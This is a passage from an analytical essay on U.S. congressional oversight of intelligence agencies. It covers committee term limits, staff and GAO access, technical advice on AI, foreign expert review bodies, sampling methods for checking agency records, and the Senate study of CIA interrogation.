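The Congressional Research Service attributes the limits to fear of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the interests of the body it oversees. The limits were meant to stop members from becoming too close to the agencies.

Congress had good reason to worry about this in the 1970s. The armed services subcommittees that had supervised the CIA until then had no term limits, and their leaders were among the most senior members of Congress. Many legislators came to think the subcommittees were too close to the agencies to judge them objectively. Stennis already had plenty of experience when he cut Schlesinger's briefing short, and more years on the committee would not have made him ask more questions.

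Secrecy also makes capture harder to notice and correct. If the members of an agriculture committee became too close to the department they supervise, a newspaper or a rival farm lobby could point it out, and an opponent could use it at the next election. Outsiders can rarely do this with a committee that works in secret. A term limit works even then, because it replaces members whether or not anyone suspects them.

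Rotation also spreads knowledge of oversight beyond the committee, a benefit that critics of the limits tend to overlook. If a committee of 24 replaces six members every two years, after eight years the House could contain up to 24 former members. These former members would have no automatic right to new secrets, but they would know how the agencies work and what a committee can reasonably demand. That helps when the committee needs votes from colleagues but can't fully explain its reasons to them. A committee whose members had served for thirty years would know more, but almost nobody outside it would understand its work.

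The earlier calculation can include capture by assuming that members lose their independence after C years. If T is no longer than C, the share of members who are both knowledgeable and independent is still 1 − L/T. If T is longer than C, the share is (C − L)/T, which falls as T rises because members serve the extra years after capture. With four years of learning and capture after ten, the share is 50 per cent under an eight-year limit, 60 per cent under a ten-year limit and 38 per cent under a sixteen-year limit. The best limit would therefore be C years, the point at which capture sets in.

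Nobody has measured how long members take to lose their independence (C), or whether this happens on any regular schedule. If it takes thirty years, an eight-year limit wastes much knowledge. If it takes five, a new member has about one useful year between learning the job and losing independence, and changing the limit can't help much either way. Supporters and opponents of the limit are in effect guessing different values of C.

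Zegart doubts that fear of capture explains the term limits, because Congress has never applied the same logic to the armed services committees. Her objection is fair, but a defender of the limits can partly answer it with her own evidence. She shows that defence firms argue in public over fighter planes and tanker aircraft, while lobbying over intelligence satellites is weaker and happens in private. The armed services committees therefore have more outsiders checking their work. This answer is weaker for special access programmes, which those committees also supervise and which outsiders can't see. If long service leads to capture whenever work is secret, the committees should be overseeing these programmes poorly, but Zegart's data don't show whether they are.

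### The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy

Congress has also overseen a secret and highly technical field through a committee without term limits. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with equal numbers of senators and representatives, to supervise the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission was the civilian agency that took over the production of nuclear weapons from the Army and later also promoted and regulated nuclear power. Representative Chet Holifield of California joined the committee at the start and stayed until he left Congress at the end of 1974.

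The Joint Committee had advantages that the intelligence committees lack. It was the only joint committee that could send legislation directly to the floor of both chambers. The Act also required the Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed", a phrase that Congress later reused for intelligence. The Congressional Research Service says that the committee was largely bipartisan, that members became experts there, and that many people considered it one of the most powerful committees in Congress. The 9/11 Commission modelled its proposed joint intelligence committee on it, and that committee would also have had no term limits.

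Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977, partly because of a perceived conflict of interest. The committee helped to set atomic energy policy and also supervised the agency that carried it out. After many years, its senior members were often reviewing programmes they had once promoted.

The committee's experts had strong views of their own and could push the Commission around, so this was not a simple case of an agency capturing its overseers. In 1956, for instance, the committee backed a bill that would have made the Commission build large power reactors, which the Commission did not want to do. But the experts pushed for more nuclear power, so an outsider who wanted someone to ask whether the country needed so much of it would have found the committee no more neutral than the Commission.

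The history supports both sides of the argument about term limits. Legislators can master a secret technical subject if they stay with it, though Graham's estimate might lead one to doubt that they could in shorter terms. Those who become experts can also grow attached to the programmes they supervise. The history can't show how much of that attachment came from long service, because the Joint Committee had unusual power over policy, and a member with two years' service might have defended its favourite projects as warmly as Holifield did. Opponents of a joint intelligence committee also dispute how effective the atomic energy committee was.

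The 9/11 Commission's proposal included a subcommittee devoted to oversight, which might have separated the people who shaped a programme from those who checked it. Rotating only that subcommittee's members would have been a compromise between keeping experts and bringing in people with no stake in past decisions.

### Limits as a way out of an unrewarding post

Zegart argues that members of Congress like the limits because they don't want to spend long on the intelligence committees. The work is difficult and takes time away from matters that voters notice, and members can say very little about it at home. The former CIA director Michael Hayden told her that "no member ever gets a bridge built or a road paved" by serving on them. In a 1996 report, the House intelligence committee itself concluded that service had more obvious drawbacks than attractions. A limit ensures that everyone can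 move to a committee that does more for their constituents.

Zegart supports this by counting "movers and shakers", her term for party leaders, the chairs and senior minority members of standing committees, and all members of the most sought-after committees, such as Appropriations. Their share of the Senate intelligence committee fell from 73 per cent in 1987 to 33 per cent in 2007, and their share of the House committee fell from 47 to 25 per cent. She infers that powerful members have increasingly avoided the work.

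The Senate decline is less striking when compared with the rest of her figures. In 1977 the share was 35 per cent, almost the same as thirty years later, so 1987 may have been the unusual year. The committee also had only 15 to 19 members, so a few appointments could change the percentage a lot. The House figures are steadier, at 44 to 47 per cent in 1978, 1987 and 1997, and their later fall is better evidence that the post had lost some of its appeal.

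Even if the post is unpopular, that doesn't fully explain the term limit, because a member who wants to leave a committee doesn't need a rule to force them out. Only members who want to stay lose anything from the limit. It may help the others indirectly, by making departure automatic and letting a party leader promise recruits that the assignment won't last for ever. House Democrats' 2005 party rules addressed the problem more directly. They let members of the intelligence committee take leave from other committees without losing seniority there, which made it easier both to join the intelligence committee and to leave it.

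Zegart's explanation also fits the Senate less well than the House. If legislators value limits as an escape route, it is odd that senators gave theirs up so readily, with no votes against in the Rules Committee. Senators may have different incentives, since she notes that intelligence work appeals to members who hope to run for president. The 9/11 Commission's report had also just drawn attention to the subject, so voting to keep the old rule would have been hard to defend that autumn. But in 1996 three major reports, including one by the House committee's own staff, recommended ending the limits, and the House still hasn't done it.

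Abolishing term limits would allow members to serve longer, but party leaders would still decide who stays. The Speaker names the Republican members of select committees. Under the 2005 Democratic rules, every Democratic seat on a select committee became vacant at the end of each Congress, and the party leader then filled it. Under either party's system, a member who became expert and troublesome could lose the seat after two years.

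### Evidence from the Senate and the states

A comparison of the two chambers' term-limit rules, which have differed since 2005 for committees with similar jobs, would be hard to interpret because the Senate changed several other things at the same time. It cut its committee from 17 members to 15, created an oversight subcommittee and gave each member a designated staff aide. According to the Congressional Research Service's *S.Res. 445*, it also moved the committee into its top category of committees and let the party leaders choose the chair and vice chair. Any improvement after 2005 could have come from the aides as easily as from longer service.

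Outside observers did not see a clear improvement either. The Congressional Research Service notes that several reports in 2011 and 2012 still used words such as "dysfunctional" and "counterproductive". But these judgements were about Congress as a whole, and the term limit had ended only in 2005, which left little time for many members to become veterans.

Senator Dianne Feinstein's service suggests what the committee might have lost under the old limit. She joined in January 2001 and became chair in 2009, when the eight-year limit would normally have forced her to leave. She then led the committee through its long study of the CIA's detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Another chair might have pursued the study with equal determination, and the committee's staff did most of the detailed work, so the case shows only that long service and vigorous oversight can go together.

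State legislatures provide a broader test because 21 states adopted term limits in the early 1990s, which let researchers compare them with states that had none. In *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, Carey, Niemi, Powell and colleagues (2006) surveyed legislators in all fifty states and found that governors and state agencies had gained influence over legislation where limits applied. The survey measured legislators' perceptions, and influence over legislation is only indirectly related to how closely anyone monitors an agency.

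Cain and Kousser's *Adapting to Term Limits* (2004) looked more directly at oversight in California, where members could serve six years in the lower house and eight in the upper. It concluded that the legislature's oversight of the executive had declined significantly and that the legislature had become less likely to alter the governor's budget. The finding is relevant because the limits were about as long as the ones Congress set for its intelligence committees. But the 1990 ballot measure that imposed California's limits also cut the legislature's spending on its own operations, including staff, so the limits may not explain all of the change.

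The state limits were also harsher because they removed members from the chamber altogether, along with their knowledge of budgets, procedure and how to get an answer from a department. A representative who leaves the House intelligence committee after eight years stays in the House and keeps those general skills, but the committee loses their specific knowledge of the agencies. That loss may matter more in secret work, where a newcomer can't make it up by reading the press or calling a lobbyist. The state findings make it more plausible that the House limit weakens oversight, but they give no reliable estimate of how much.

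## Staff, auditors and expert review bodies

Legislators who lack the time or background to master intelligence can rely on people who work on it full time. In Congress, most of this help comes from committee staff. Congress also has auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and, on technical questions, a changing group of fellows and company representatives. Several other countries have permanent expert bodies whose members inspect the secret services' files themselves.

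### How many staff the committees have

*A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee*, from the Federation of American Scientists, quotes a 1992 estimate by Mary Sturtevant, who worked for the committee, that about a dozen full-time budget staff served the intelligence and appropriations committees of both chambers. They reviewed the work of tens of thousands of people. Few senators had time to go through technical material under the secrecy rules, so these aides drafted most of the detailed recommendations to cut, expand or create programmes, and the senators then decided on them. The budget documents drew attention to new projects, and most continuing programmes went unexamined.

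The Senate intelligence committee has about as many staff now as when it began. Zegart counted 40 full-time staff in 1977 and 34 in 2007, while the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee grew by 59 per cent. Petersen and Wolanin (2023), in *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*, counted 43 in 2013, 36 in 2020 and 42 in 2022, the latest year they cover. They used the Senate's telephone directories, which may list people who have left or miss people who have just arrived. The apparent rise after 2007 may therefore be partly due to the change of method, and differences of a few people between years mean little. Staff numbers across all Senate committees rose by only 10 per cent between 1977 and 2022, so the intelligence committee's lack of growth is not unusual within the Senate.

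Tommy Ross, a former senior defence and intelligence adviser to the Senate Democratic leader Harry Reid, notes in *At a Crossroads, Part II* (2018) that five intelligence agencies had been created since 1987, while the committees' staff numbers had stayed roughly level. By Ross's count, the staff had to follow 17 agencies and six technical methods of collecting intelligence. Forty people spread evenly over 17 agencies would be fewer than three per agency, even if none of them did legal or administrative work. Ross also calculates that the intelligence budget was more than 18,000 times the House committee's budget, but this ratio is a less useful measure of workload than the range of subjects, because a satellite costs far more than the salary of someone who can judge whether it is needed.

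The House intelligence committee has received more money. In 2017 a House panel backed a 31 per cent increase in the committee's budget, to $6.1 million, according to The Intercept's *Congress to Get More Money to Scrutinize Government Surveillance and Spies* (2017). The committee requested up to $9.5 million for 2025 and $9.7 million for 2026, according to LegisTrack's *Providing amounts for the expenses of the Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2025). It may have received a different amount, and a larger budget may pay for better salaries or secure equipment instead of more people. Zegart found in 2011 that the committee's staff had grown but was still smaller than the staffs of the Armed Services and Banking committees.

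The staff who deal with the money are fewer still. In 2009 the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, which also handles intelligence spending, had seven professional staff for a budget of $636 billion, or about $91 billion each. Intelligence made up less than a tenth of the total, and the staff had to divide their attention between it and other spending, such as aircraft carriers and soldiers' pay.

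### What staff may see and whom they work for

The headcount overstates how many people can work on any one secret programme. Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments and clear people for each one separately. According to Ross, some committee staff may have access to sensitive activities of the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, while others have access to certain CIA information. Often fewer than ten staff can oversee a given issue. Officials sometimes brief members without their staff, and the executive has limited how many staff may have access.

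This can exclude a committee's own expert from discussions where that expertise is needed. It also makes duplication harder to notice, since an aide who follows one agency may not be allowed to know that another is building something similar. Ross wants the committees to decide which of their staff need access. In *Enhancing Congressional Intelligence Committee Effectiveness* (Center for a New American Security, 2019), Carrie Cordero sees no credible, evidence-based argument that clearing perhaps dozens more congressional aides would cause undue harm, provided they pass the same vetting as comparable executive officials.

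Committee staff normally answer to the chair or the senior minority member, which is a problem for a junior member who disagrees with both. The designated aides that the Senate introduced in 2004 help because each represents one senator. According to the Congressional Research Service, the same reform split staff funding 60 to 40 between the majority and the minority, so the minority can hire investigators whom the chair does not control. However, the designated aides may reduce the number of people doing the committee's shared work. The committee had 15 members in 2007, so if Zegart's count of 34 staff included their designated aides, only 19 people worked for the committee as a whole.

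The House has no equivalent. Ross thinks it should copy the Senate, and the Congressional Research Service reports that supporters see no obvious drawback except the cost. Cordero, writing for CNAS, is more doubtful, arguing that two-year terms would give members and aides little time to build a working relationship, that the House committee is larger (22 members in 2019, against 15 in the Senate), and that few people in the House want the change. The argument about terms is weak, since representatives already employ personal aides under the same electoral calendar. The committee's size would mainly add to the cost. The lack of support could block the change even if the aides would be useful.

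### Hiring from the agencies

The quickest way for committees to get staff who understand intelligence is to hire them from the agencies. FAS describes former intelligence employees as heavily over-represented among the committees' professional staff. They know how a programme works, which documents to request and which office keeps them, and they usually already have a clearance. They may also share the agencies' assumptions, and those who hope to return have a reason to avoid antagonising their former employers. FAS adds that it is hard to think of a staff member who joined after a career in civil liberties, privacy or government accountability.

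FAS gives no count, and its examples suggest that former insiders don't always protect the agencies. Sturtevant had worked in intelligence before she published her frank account of how little the committees could examine. Vicki Divoll, another former intelligence employee, became the Senate committee's general counsel. In 2013, after leaving the committee, she gave the news site Talking Points Memo an interview about how oversight worked, but the committee blocked its use because the information was "committee sensitive".

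The lack of people from other backgrounds is probably the more serious problem. A former interception analyst can tell senators whether a new system collects what the agency claims, but someone who has spent years on privacy cases may be quicker to ask why the agency needs to collect it. A staff of about forty has room for both, although the privacy specialist would have to wait for a clearance and then learn the agencies' vocabulary.

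Large investigations also draw staff away from routine work. In the decade before 2018, the committees spent years investigating each of several subjects, including the intelligence that preceded the Iraq war, the CIA's interrogations and Russian interference in the 2016 election. Ross proposes giving the committees permanent, nonpartisan investigators, so that the person who normally monitors satellite spending isn't reassigned whenever there is a scandal.

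### The auditors and the 2011 directive

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a fifteen-year term, and its auditors can stay with a subject much longer than most legislators. They are among a committee's strongest tools in most fields, but they have been much less useful for intelligence. Zegart writes that the intelligence agencies and the Justice Department insisted on keeping GAO out of the CIA and many other agencies for more than forty years. When she wrote, about a thousand GAO employees held Top Secret clearances, but only 73 were cleared for sensitive compartmented information.

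The Congressional Research Service describes the 2010 intelligence authorisation act as reaffirming GAO's authority to audit intelligence agencies at Congress's request. Zegart thought the act made such audits "possible but unlikely", because it let the Director of National Intelligence decide GAO's role. Aftergood (2011) was more hopeful, and wrote in *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* that GAO's role might soon expand.

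The resulting directive, *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gave some support to both. It requires agencies to presume that they will cooperate with GAO. They may not refuse GAO categorically, or withhold information only because the national intelligence budget pays for the programme. Before turning down a request, they must look for another way to meet it, and they must explain any refusal in writing.

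The exceptions are large, however. For an audit of "core national intelligence capabilities and activities", agencies generally may not give GAO information that falls within the intelligence committees' remit. The directive defines these capabilities and activities as including collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence and intelligence funding. It also bars agencies from giving GAO any information on sources and methods or on covert action. This leaves GAO mostly with finished intelligence reports, government-wide administration and whatever an agency head agrees to release case by case.

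Congress created the intelligence committees to examine the agencies, yet the directive treats the committees' remit as a reason to withhold material from GAO, Congress's own auditor. Some restriction is defensible, because GAO works for many committees, and a chair with no responsibility for intelligence could otherwise use it to get round the rules on access. But the executive could meet that concern by opening core intelligence activities to GAO only when one of the intelligence committees requests the audit.

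GAO also has little recourse when an agency refuses to provide records. The law lets the Comptroller General sue in most such disputes, but not over activities that the President has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence.

### What the auditors do now

GAO made 122 recommendations to the Director of National Intelligence between July 2011 and September 2025 (GAO 2025). The unclassified ones that remain open give an idea of what its auditors can examine. They concern the revocation of security clearances, the transfer of clearances between agencies, the use of commercial satellite images and the inventory of secure rooms. Two of the three on secure rooms would make them easier for disabled employees to use, with features such as automatic door openers and tactile signs. Such audits are useful, since delays in clearing staff can harm an agency, but they don't show a senator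 whether an interception programme is effective or lawful.

Other recommendations are classified, so the public list could make the auditors' work look narrower than it is. GAO describes all 44 open recommendations, including the classified ones, as concerning management, facilities, the workforce and personnel vetting. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026) mentions counterterrorism among the subjects of four sensitive or classified items, which suggests that the auditors sometimes examine matters closer to operations than the public list shows.

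The Director's office has often not responded to GAO's recommendations. Of the 122 recommendations, it had carried out 72 (59 per cent) by September 2025, but it had not commented on 55 when GAO sent the drafts. It had never formally commented on 37 of the 44 still open. A 2022 law requires the Director to report on open recommendations within 120 days of an annual letter from GAO. Officials told GAO that they would not answer the 2024 letter, partly because of changes in leadership and organisation.

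In July 2026 GAO put the office's implementation rate at 48 per cent, against 77 per cent across the government, for recommendations made five years earlier. The office receives only about nine recommendations a year on average, so a few decisions can change its rate considerably. The number of priority recommendations fell from 14 to six between May 2025 and June 2026, mainly because GAO removed the priority label from eight of them. The office carried out only one, and GAO added one.

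GAO can audit the Pentagon's ordinary programmes more freely, and in 2026 it published findings on the department's use of AI. Under the 2011 directive, departments' own access rules still apply unless GAO seeks national intelligence information about programmes in the national intelligence budget. GAO could therefore have access to one computer system but not to a similar one that a different budget pays for.

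### The Office of Technology Assessment

From 1972 to 1995 Congress had a separate source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Transformer's 2026 article *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* credits it with about 750 reports. Committee leaders requested the studies, and a board of twelve legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The requesting committee received the full report, and all members of Congress could read a summary. Responses ranged from quick reactions to analyses that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

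OTA also advised on defence technology. In 1984 it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who later became Secretary of Defense, on whether weapons in space could stop Soviet nuclear missiles, as President Reagan hoped. Carter, who had access to classified studies, concluded that the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence was too remote to be a basis for national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. OTA sent it to outside experts for review and then stood by it.

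Much of Carter's reasoning used physics that other specialists could check without knowing any secrets. Technical advisers can therefore narrow the expertise gap without full access to a programme, at least when the question is whether it could work. They are less help when a system plainly works and legislators need to know how officials are using it, because that information is in the agency's own records.

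Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995 as part of the drive for smaller government led by Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House. It also cut its own committees. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023) shows House committee staff falling by about a third in one year, from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,258 in 1995. By 2023 there were 1,170. Closing OTA saved little relative to federal spending. The office cost $22 million a year at the end, about $45 million in today's money, although the researcher Zach Graves told Transformer that an equivalent would now need closer to $100 million.

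In 2019 GAO set up a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team to take on much of OTA's old work. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research organisation, calls it "better than nothing" but not a full replacement for OTA. It also has a handicap in reviewing secret programmes that OTA did not have, because its analysts belong to GAO and so face the limits in the 2011 directive when they ask an intelligence agency for information.

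### Who explains AI to Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a nearly 270-page draft law on frontier AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy institute, told Transformer that congressional aides often come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. He sees a shortage of technical talent throughout Congress, especially on the right.

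Companies fill much of the gap with briefings. Many of the people who understand AI best work for the developers, which pay far more than Congress can. In the year before the article appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though Google and Meta also lobby on many other subjects. A company's engineers may give accurate answers, but the company chooses which subjects to raise. Hammond gives the example of Nvidia, which employs many chip experts and has a direct financial interest in chip export rules.

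Fellowships bring in people who are less tied to one company. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places them in Congress and federal agencies. Hammond's institute trains congressional staff and takes policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Critics complain that some of these schemes have links to the technology industry. Kosar supports the fellowships, particularly where they persuade skilled people to stay, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire.

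A fellow's usefulness on secret work also depends on which office they work in. A computer scientist in a representative's own office can explain how a model works but, like the other aides there, can't read most of the intelligence files on how an agency uses it. Fellows usually stay for a year or two, and getting a clearance can take up a good part of that time. For classified AI programmes, permanent committee posts would be a better use of Congress's money, even if the people they attracted were less brilliant. Kosar similarly concedes that, on public expertise in general, Congress won't get people at the cutting edge but can get people who know far more than the average legislator.

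Transformer also cites solutions from abroad, of mixed relevance. Germany kept a counterpart to OTA, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag, and was among the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI, about six months after ChatGPT appeared. In Britain, the technology department brings in people from industry on year-long secondments, and the government's AI Security Institute can pay more than normal civil service rates. But both British schemes put experts in the executive, so they may improve government while leaving Parliament even further behind the officials it supervises.

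### Expert bodies with their own access

In several countries, a permanent body of judges, lawyers or technical specialists inspects intelligence agencies. Its members see raw files, which few legislators have time to read, and they can stay when the government changes.

The Dutch system has the most developed technical oversight. Under a 2017 law, a committee called the TIB checks whether a minister's approval is lawful before the intelligence services use certain powers, such as hacking or bulk interception. If it finds the approval unlawful, the service may not go ahead. At least two of its three members must be experienced judges, and the third has usually been a technical expert. A separate committee, the CTIVD, checks what the services do afterwards. It has access to their systems and employs technical staff, and its reviews have covered the automated analysis of large collections of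 data. It publishes reports that the minister sends to parliament, with classified parts kept separate. A temporary law that took effect in 2024 lets the CTIVD halt some cyber operations it considers unlawful, and allows the minister to appeal to the country's highest administrative court.

Norway's parliament elects the seven members of its EOS Committee, but sitting legislators may not serve on it. The committee can enter the services' premises and search their archives, except for some especially sensitive foreign intelligence material. Its secretariat includes technical specialists. The committee generally cannot give the services orders, so its influence depends on criticism and on its reports to parliament, although it can ask a court in Oslo to stop one kind of bulk collection.

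In 2019 Canada created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, which works alongside the committee of parliamentarians. The agency may examine national security work in any federal department and see any information except cabinet confidences. This broad remit avoids the American problem of one committee overseeing the military and another the intelligence agencies. The government appoints the agency's members after consulting party leaders, and Parliament receives a censored version of the agency's annual report.

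Germany relies more heavily on judges. The Parliamentary Oversight Panel appoints the members of the G10 Commission, which decides whether interceptions that affect protected communications are lawful and necessary. In 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court found the controls on the foreign intelligence service's technical surveillance inadequate, and since 2022 an Independent Control Council has supervised that surveillance. The panel elects six former federal judges to the council for twelve years, and they can make binding decisions on surveillance measures. A second branch of the council carries out administrative checks.

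Expert review bodies are strongest on legality. A Dutch or German reviewer can stop an unlawful interception, which no American congressional committee can do by its own decision. Ministers and legislators still largely have to judge whether a lawful programme is worth its cost or sensible as foreign policy. An expert body's approval may make legislators less inclined to ask these questions, because they can assume that someone better informed has already looked. Expert bodies also help parliament only if enough of what they learn reaches it, and a public report with the important pages removed may reassure members without telling them much.

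### The American privacy board

The closest federal equivalent in the United States is the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effects on privacy and civil liberties. Congress created it in 2004 as part of the White House and made it an independent agency in 2007. The President appoints its five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Board may obtain relevant classified records from executive agencies, and it reports to Congress and the President. It publishes as much as secrecy allows, including its 2014 finding on the bulk collection of phone records.

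The Board's mandate is narrower than those of its foreign counterparts. It would cover an AI system that helps select terrorism suspects, but probably not one that helps plan a covert operation against a foreign government. The Board also cannot stop a programme. It has had some technical knowledge of its own, however. Edward Felten, a computer scientist, was a member until 2025. The Board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism in 2024, and its staff published a report on facial recognition at airports in 2025.

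The Board needs three members for a quorum and had no quorum from early 2017 until October 2018. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member in office, and two of those removed sued. Without a quorum the Board cannot adopt reports or open new reviews in its own name, though its staff can continue some work. Long terms and a balance between the parties, which were meant to shield the Board from pressure, gave little practical protection against a President willing to dismiss members. A committee's own staff are safer because Congress employs them and only legislators can dismiss them.

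### The options compared

| Source of knowledge | Access to secrets | Expertise | Independence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committee staff | High, but divided by compartment and subject to executive limits | Strong on the agencies, thinner on new technology | Answer to the committee's leaders; many come from the agencies | Moderate; depends on chairs and on demand for investigations |
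| Designated Senate aides | Similar to other committee staff | Depends on whom each senator chooses | Answer to one senator, so can differ from the chair | Tied to the senator's place on the committee |
| GAO auditors | Good on administration, poor on core intelligence work | Strong on management and cost, with a growing technology team | Work for Congress and publish much of what they find | High |
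| A technology office like OTA | Varies; can do much with open science | High on whether a technology can work | Governed by both parties in Congress | High while Congress funds it |
| Fellows | Low in most House offices | Often current and technical | Vary with who pays for the scheme | Low |
| Company briefings | None to government secrets, but detailed knowledge of the company's products | Very high | Low where the company's interests are at stake | Continues while the company wants influence |
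| Expert bodies in the Netherlands, Norway, Canada and Germany | High, including direct access to files | Strong on law, with some technical staff | High, though governments or parliaments choose the members | High |
| US privacy board | High within counterterrorism | Legal, with some technical knowledge | Weak against a President willing to dismiss members | Low; repeatedly without a quorum |

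## Checking what the executive says

Even a committee with capable staff usually starts from the agency's own account of itself. Officials choose the period, the examples and the level of detail. They can give a false impression without lying, for example by describing only a programme's three best results. The official who gives the briefing may also be wrong in good faith, because the facts reached them through several layers of summary.

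People inside the executive have the same problem. In 2003 David Addington, counsel to Vice President Dick Cheney, asked the CIA's general counsel, Scott Muller, about videotaping prisoners during waterboarding, an interrogation method that brings them close to drowning. According to *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation* (Feinstein, 2014), Muller answered that tapes "were not being made". He did not mention that the agency still had tapes it had made earlier.

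### Six methods, from weakest to strongest

The table orders six ways of checking an agency's account by how hard it is to get a misleading account past them.

| Method | How an agency could still mislead | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Leave things out or answer narrowly, often with no full record to compare later | Little time, but members must think of the right questions on the spot |
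| Written report | Leave things out, in a text that the committee can later hold against other evidence | Someone has to read it closely |
| Original documents | Withhold or destroy the revealing ones, or never write them | Months or years of staff time |
| Interviews with the people who did the work | Get several people to keep to the same false story under follow-up questions | Witnesses must be free to talk, and questioners must know the subject |
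| Inspector general's inquiry | Deceive or obstruct an investigator who works inside the agency | The committee does not control the scope or the timing |
| Random sample of records | Falsify records in general, because nobody knows which ones reviewers will draw | Needs a complete list of records, and measures how common faults are without explaining them |

Documents are better evidence than reports because officials mostly wrote them for colleagues, often before anyone expected a legislator to read them. An inspector general investigates an agency from inside, with some legal independence, and reports to its head and to the legislature. Being inside gives inspectors general better access than most committees have, but an uncooperative director can take away much of that advantage.

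The methods also work better together, since investigators can use documents to decide whom to question and what to ask. Norway's expert committee can search the services' archives itself, whereas an American committee normally has to request the files and negotiate over them.

### What a clean sample can establish

Suppose an agency holds ten million records of database searches, and a committee wants to know how many of the searches broke the rules. The committee's staff examine 300 randomly chosen records and find no violations.

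If the true fault rate is p, the chance that all 300 sampled records are clean is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a fault rate of 1 per cent, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, and at higher rates it is smaller still. A clean sample therefore supports 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. But 1 per cent of ten million records is 100,000, so the agency could have broken the rules 100,000 times and the committee's sample could still be clean.

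A convenient approximation is that the upper limit equals three divided by the number of clean records.

| Records drawn, all clean | Highest plausible fault rate (95% confidence) | Faults this would allow in ten million records |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

The size of the whole collection hardly affects the rate, as long as the collection is much larger than the sample, but it greatly affects the number of faults. Whether 100,000 faults are tolerable depends on what they are. A committee might accept that many misspelt names but not that many unlawful searches. Sampling is also a poor way to find rare, serious abuses. If officials had used the database to spy on fifty political opponents, searching once for each opponent, a sample of 300 would have less than a one in 600 chance of including any of those searches.

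The calculation holds only if reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to about 2 per cent, or 200,000 faults, so a committee that doesn't understand the subject learns less from the same sample. The committee's staff must also draw the sample themselves, from a list that includes every relevant record.

Faults may also be concentrated at one site. If a single overseas site produces one record in every thousand, a random sample of 300 records will miss that site about three times in four. Staff can deal with this by drawing a separate sample from each site, provided they know the site exists.

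### The Senate study of CIA interrogation

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons abroad. It subjected at least 39 of them to what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, such as waterboarding, slamming them against walls and keeping them awake for up to 180 hours. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is the fullest public account of an American committee checking an agency's claims against the agency's own files.

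The CIA first briefed the committee's leaders on the techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. The chair, Senator Bob Graham, asked for more information. The CIA did not respond, and its officials noted in internal messages that he would leave the committee in January. The other members learned of the techniques on 6 September 2006, the day President George W. Bush publicly acknowledged the programme. By then, 117 of the 119 known prisoners had entered custody.

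The committee might not have pursued the matter further if *The New York Times* had not revealed in December 2007 that CIA officers had destroyed videotapes of the interrogation of two prisoners, Abu Zubaydah and Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told the committee that this had been acceptable, partly because Congress had never asked to see the tapes, but the committee had not known they existed. Feinstein told the Senate that CIA emails later showed that officers destroyed the tapes shortly after the agency's lawyers raised the concern that Congress might find out about them.

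Hayden offered the committee the CIA's written cables instead, calling them "a more than adequate representation of the tapes". Two staff members from each party read the cables and finished a summary by early 2009. The cables described brutal, round-the-clock interrogations that bore little resemblance to those in Hayden's testimony. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to review the whole programme.

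The CIA insisted that the staff work in a building it leased, not in the Senate. Between early 2009 and late 2012, a small group reviewed more than 6.3 million pages of cables, emails, chat messages, memoranda and interview transcripts. Ten people working every weekday would each have had to read more than 600 pages a day, so the staff must have relied heavily on searching and selecting. They wrote a report of more than 6,700 pages, which the committee approved by 9 votes to 6 in December 2012. The committee published a summary of about 500 pages two years later, after long negotiations over what to black out.

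| What the CIA said | What the committee found in its records |
|---|---|
| Interrogators began with the least coercive technique possible | Interrogators usually used the techniques as soon as a prisoner arrived, and kept up the treatment of Abu Zubaydah almost without a break for 17 days |
| It had held fewer than 100 people and used the techniques on less than a third of them | At least 119 people held, and at least 39 subjected to the techniques |
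| It had carefully vetted and trained the interrogators (told to the Justice Department) | Training started more than three months after the techniques were in use, and some officers had records of violence |
| The techniques produced "otherwise unavailable" intelligence that saved lives | None of the 20 leading examples supported this |

The last row matters most, because the CIA had used the examples to justify the programme to the White House, Congress and the Justice Department. The committee used the CIA's own standard, that the techniques had to have produced information the government could not get elsewhere. For each example, staff checked whether the prisoner's information had anything to do with the success, whether he gave it before or after the CIA used the techniques on him, whether the government already had it from another source, and whether the plot was real. Every example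 failed at least one of these checks.

Much of this test depends on dates, which documents record well. If a cable shows that the CIA knew a name in March, a prisoner who gave the same name in August was confirming it, even if officials later told Congress that the prisoner had revealed it.

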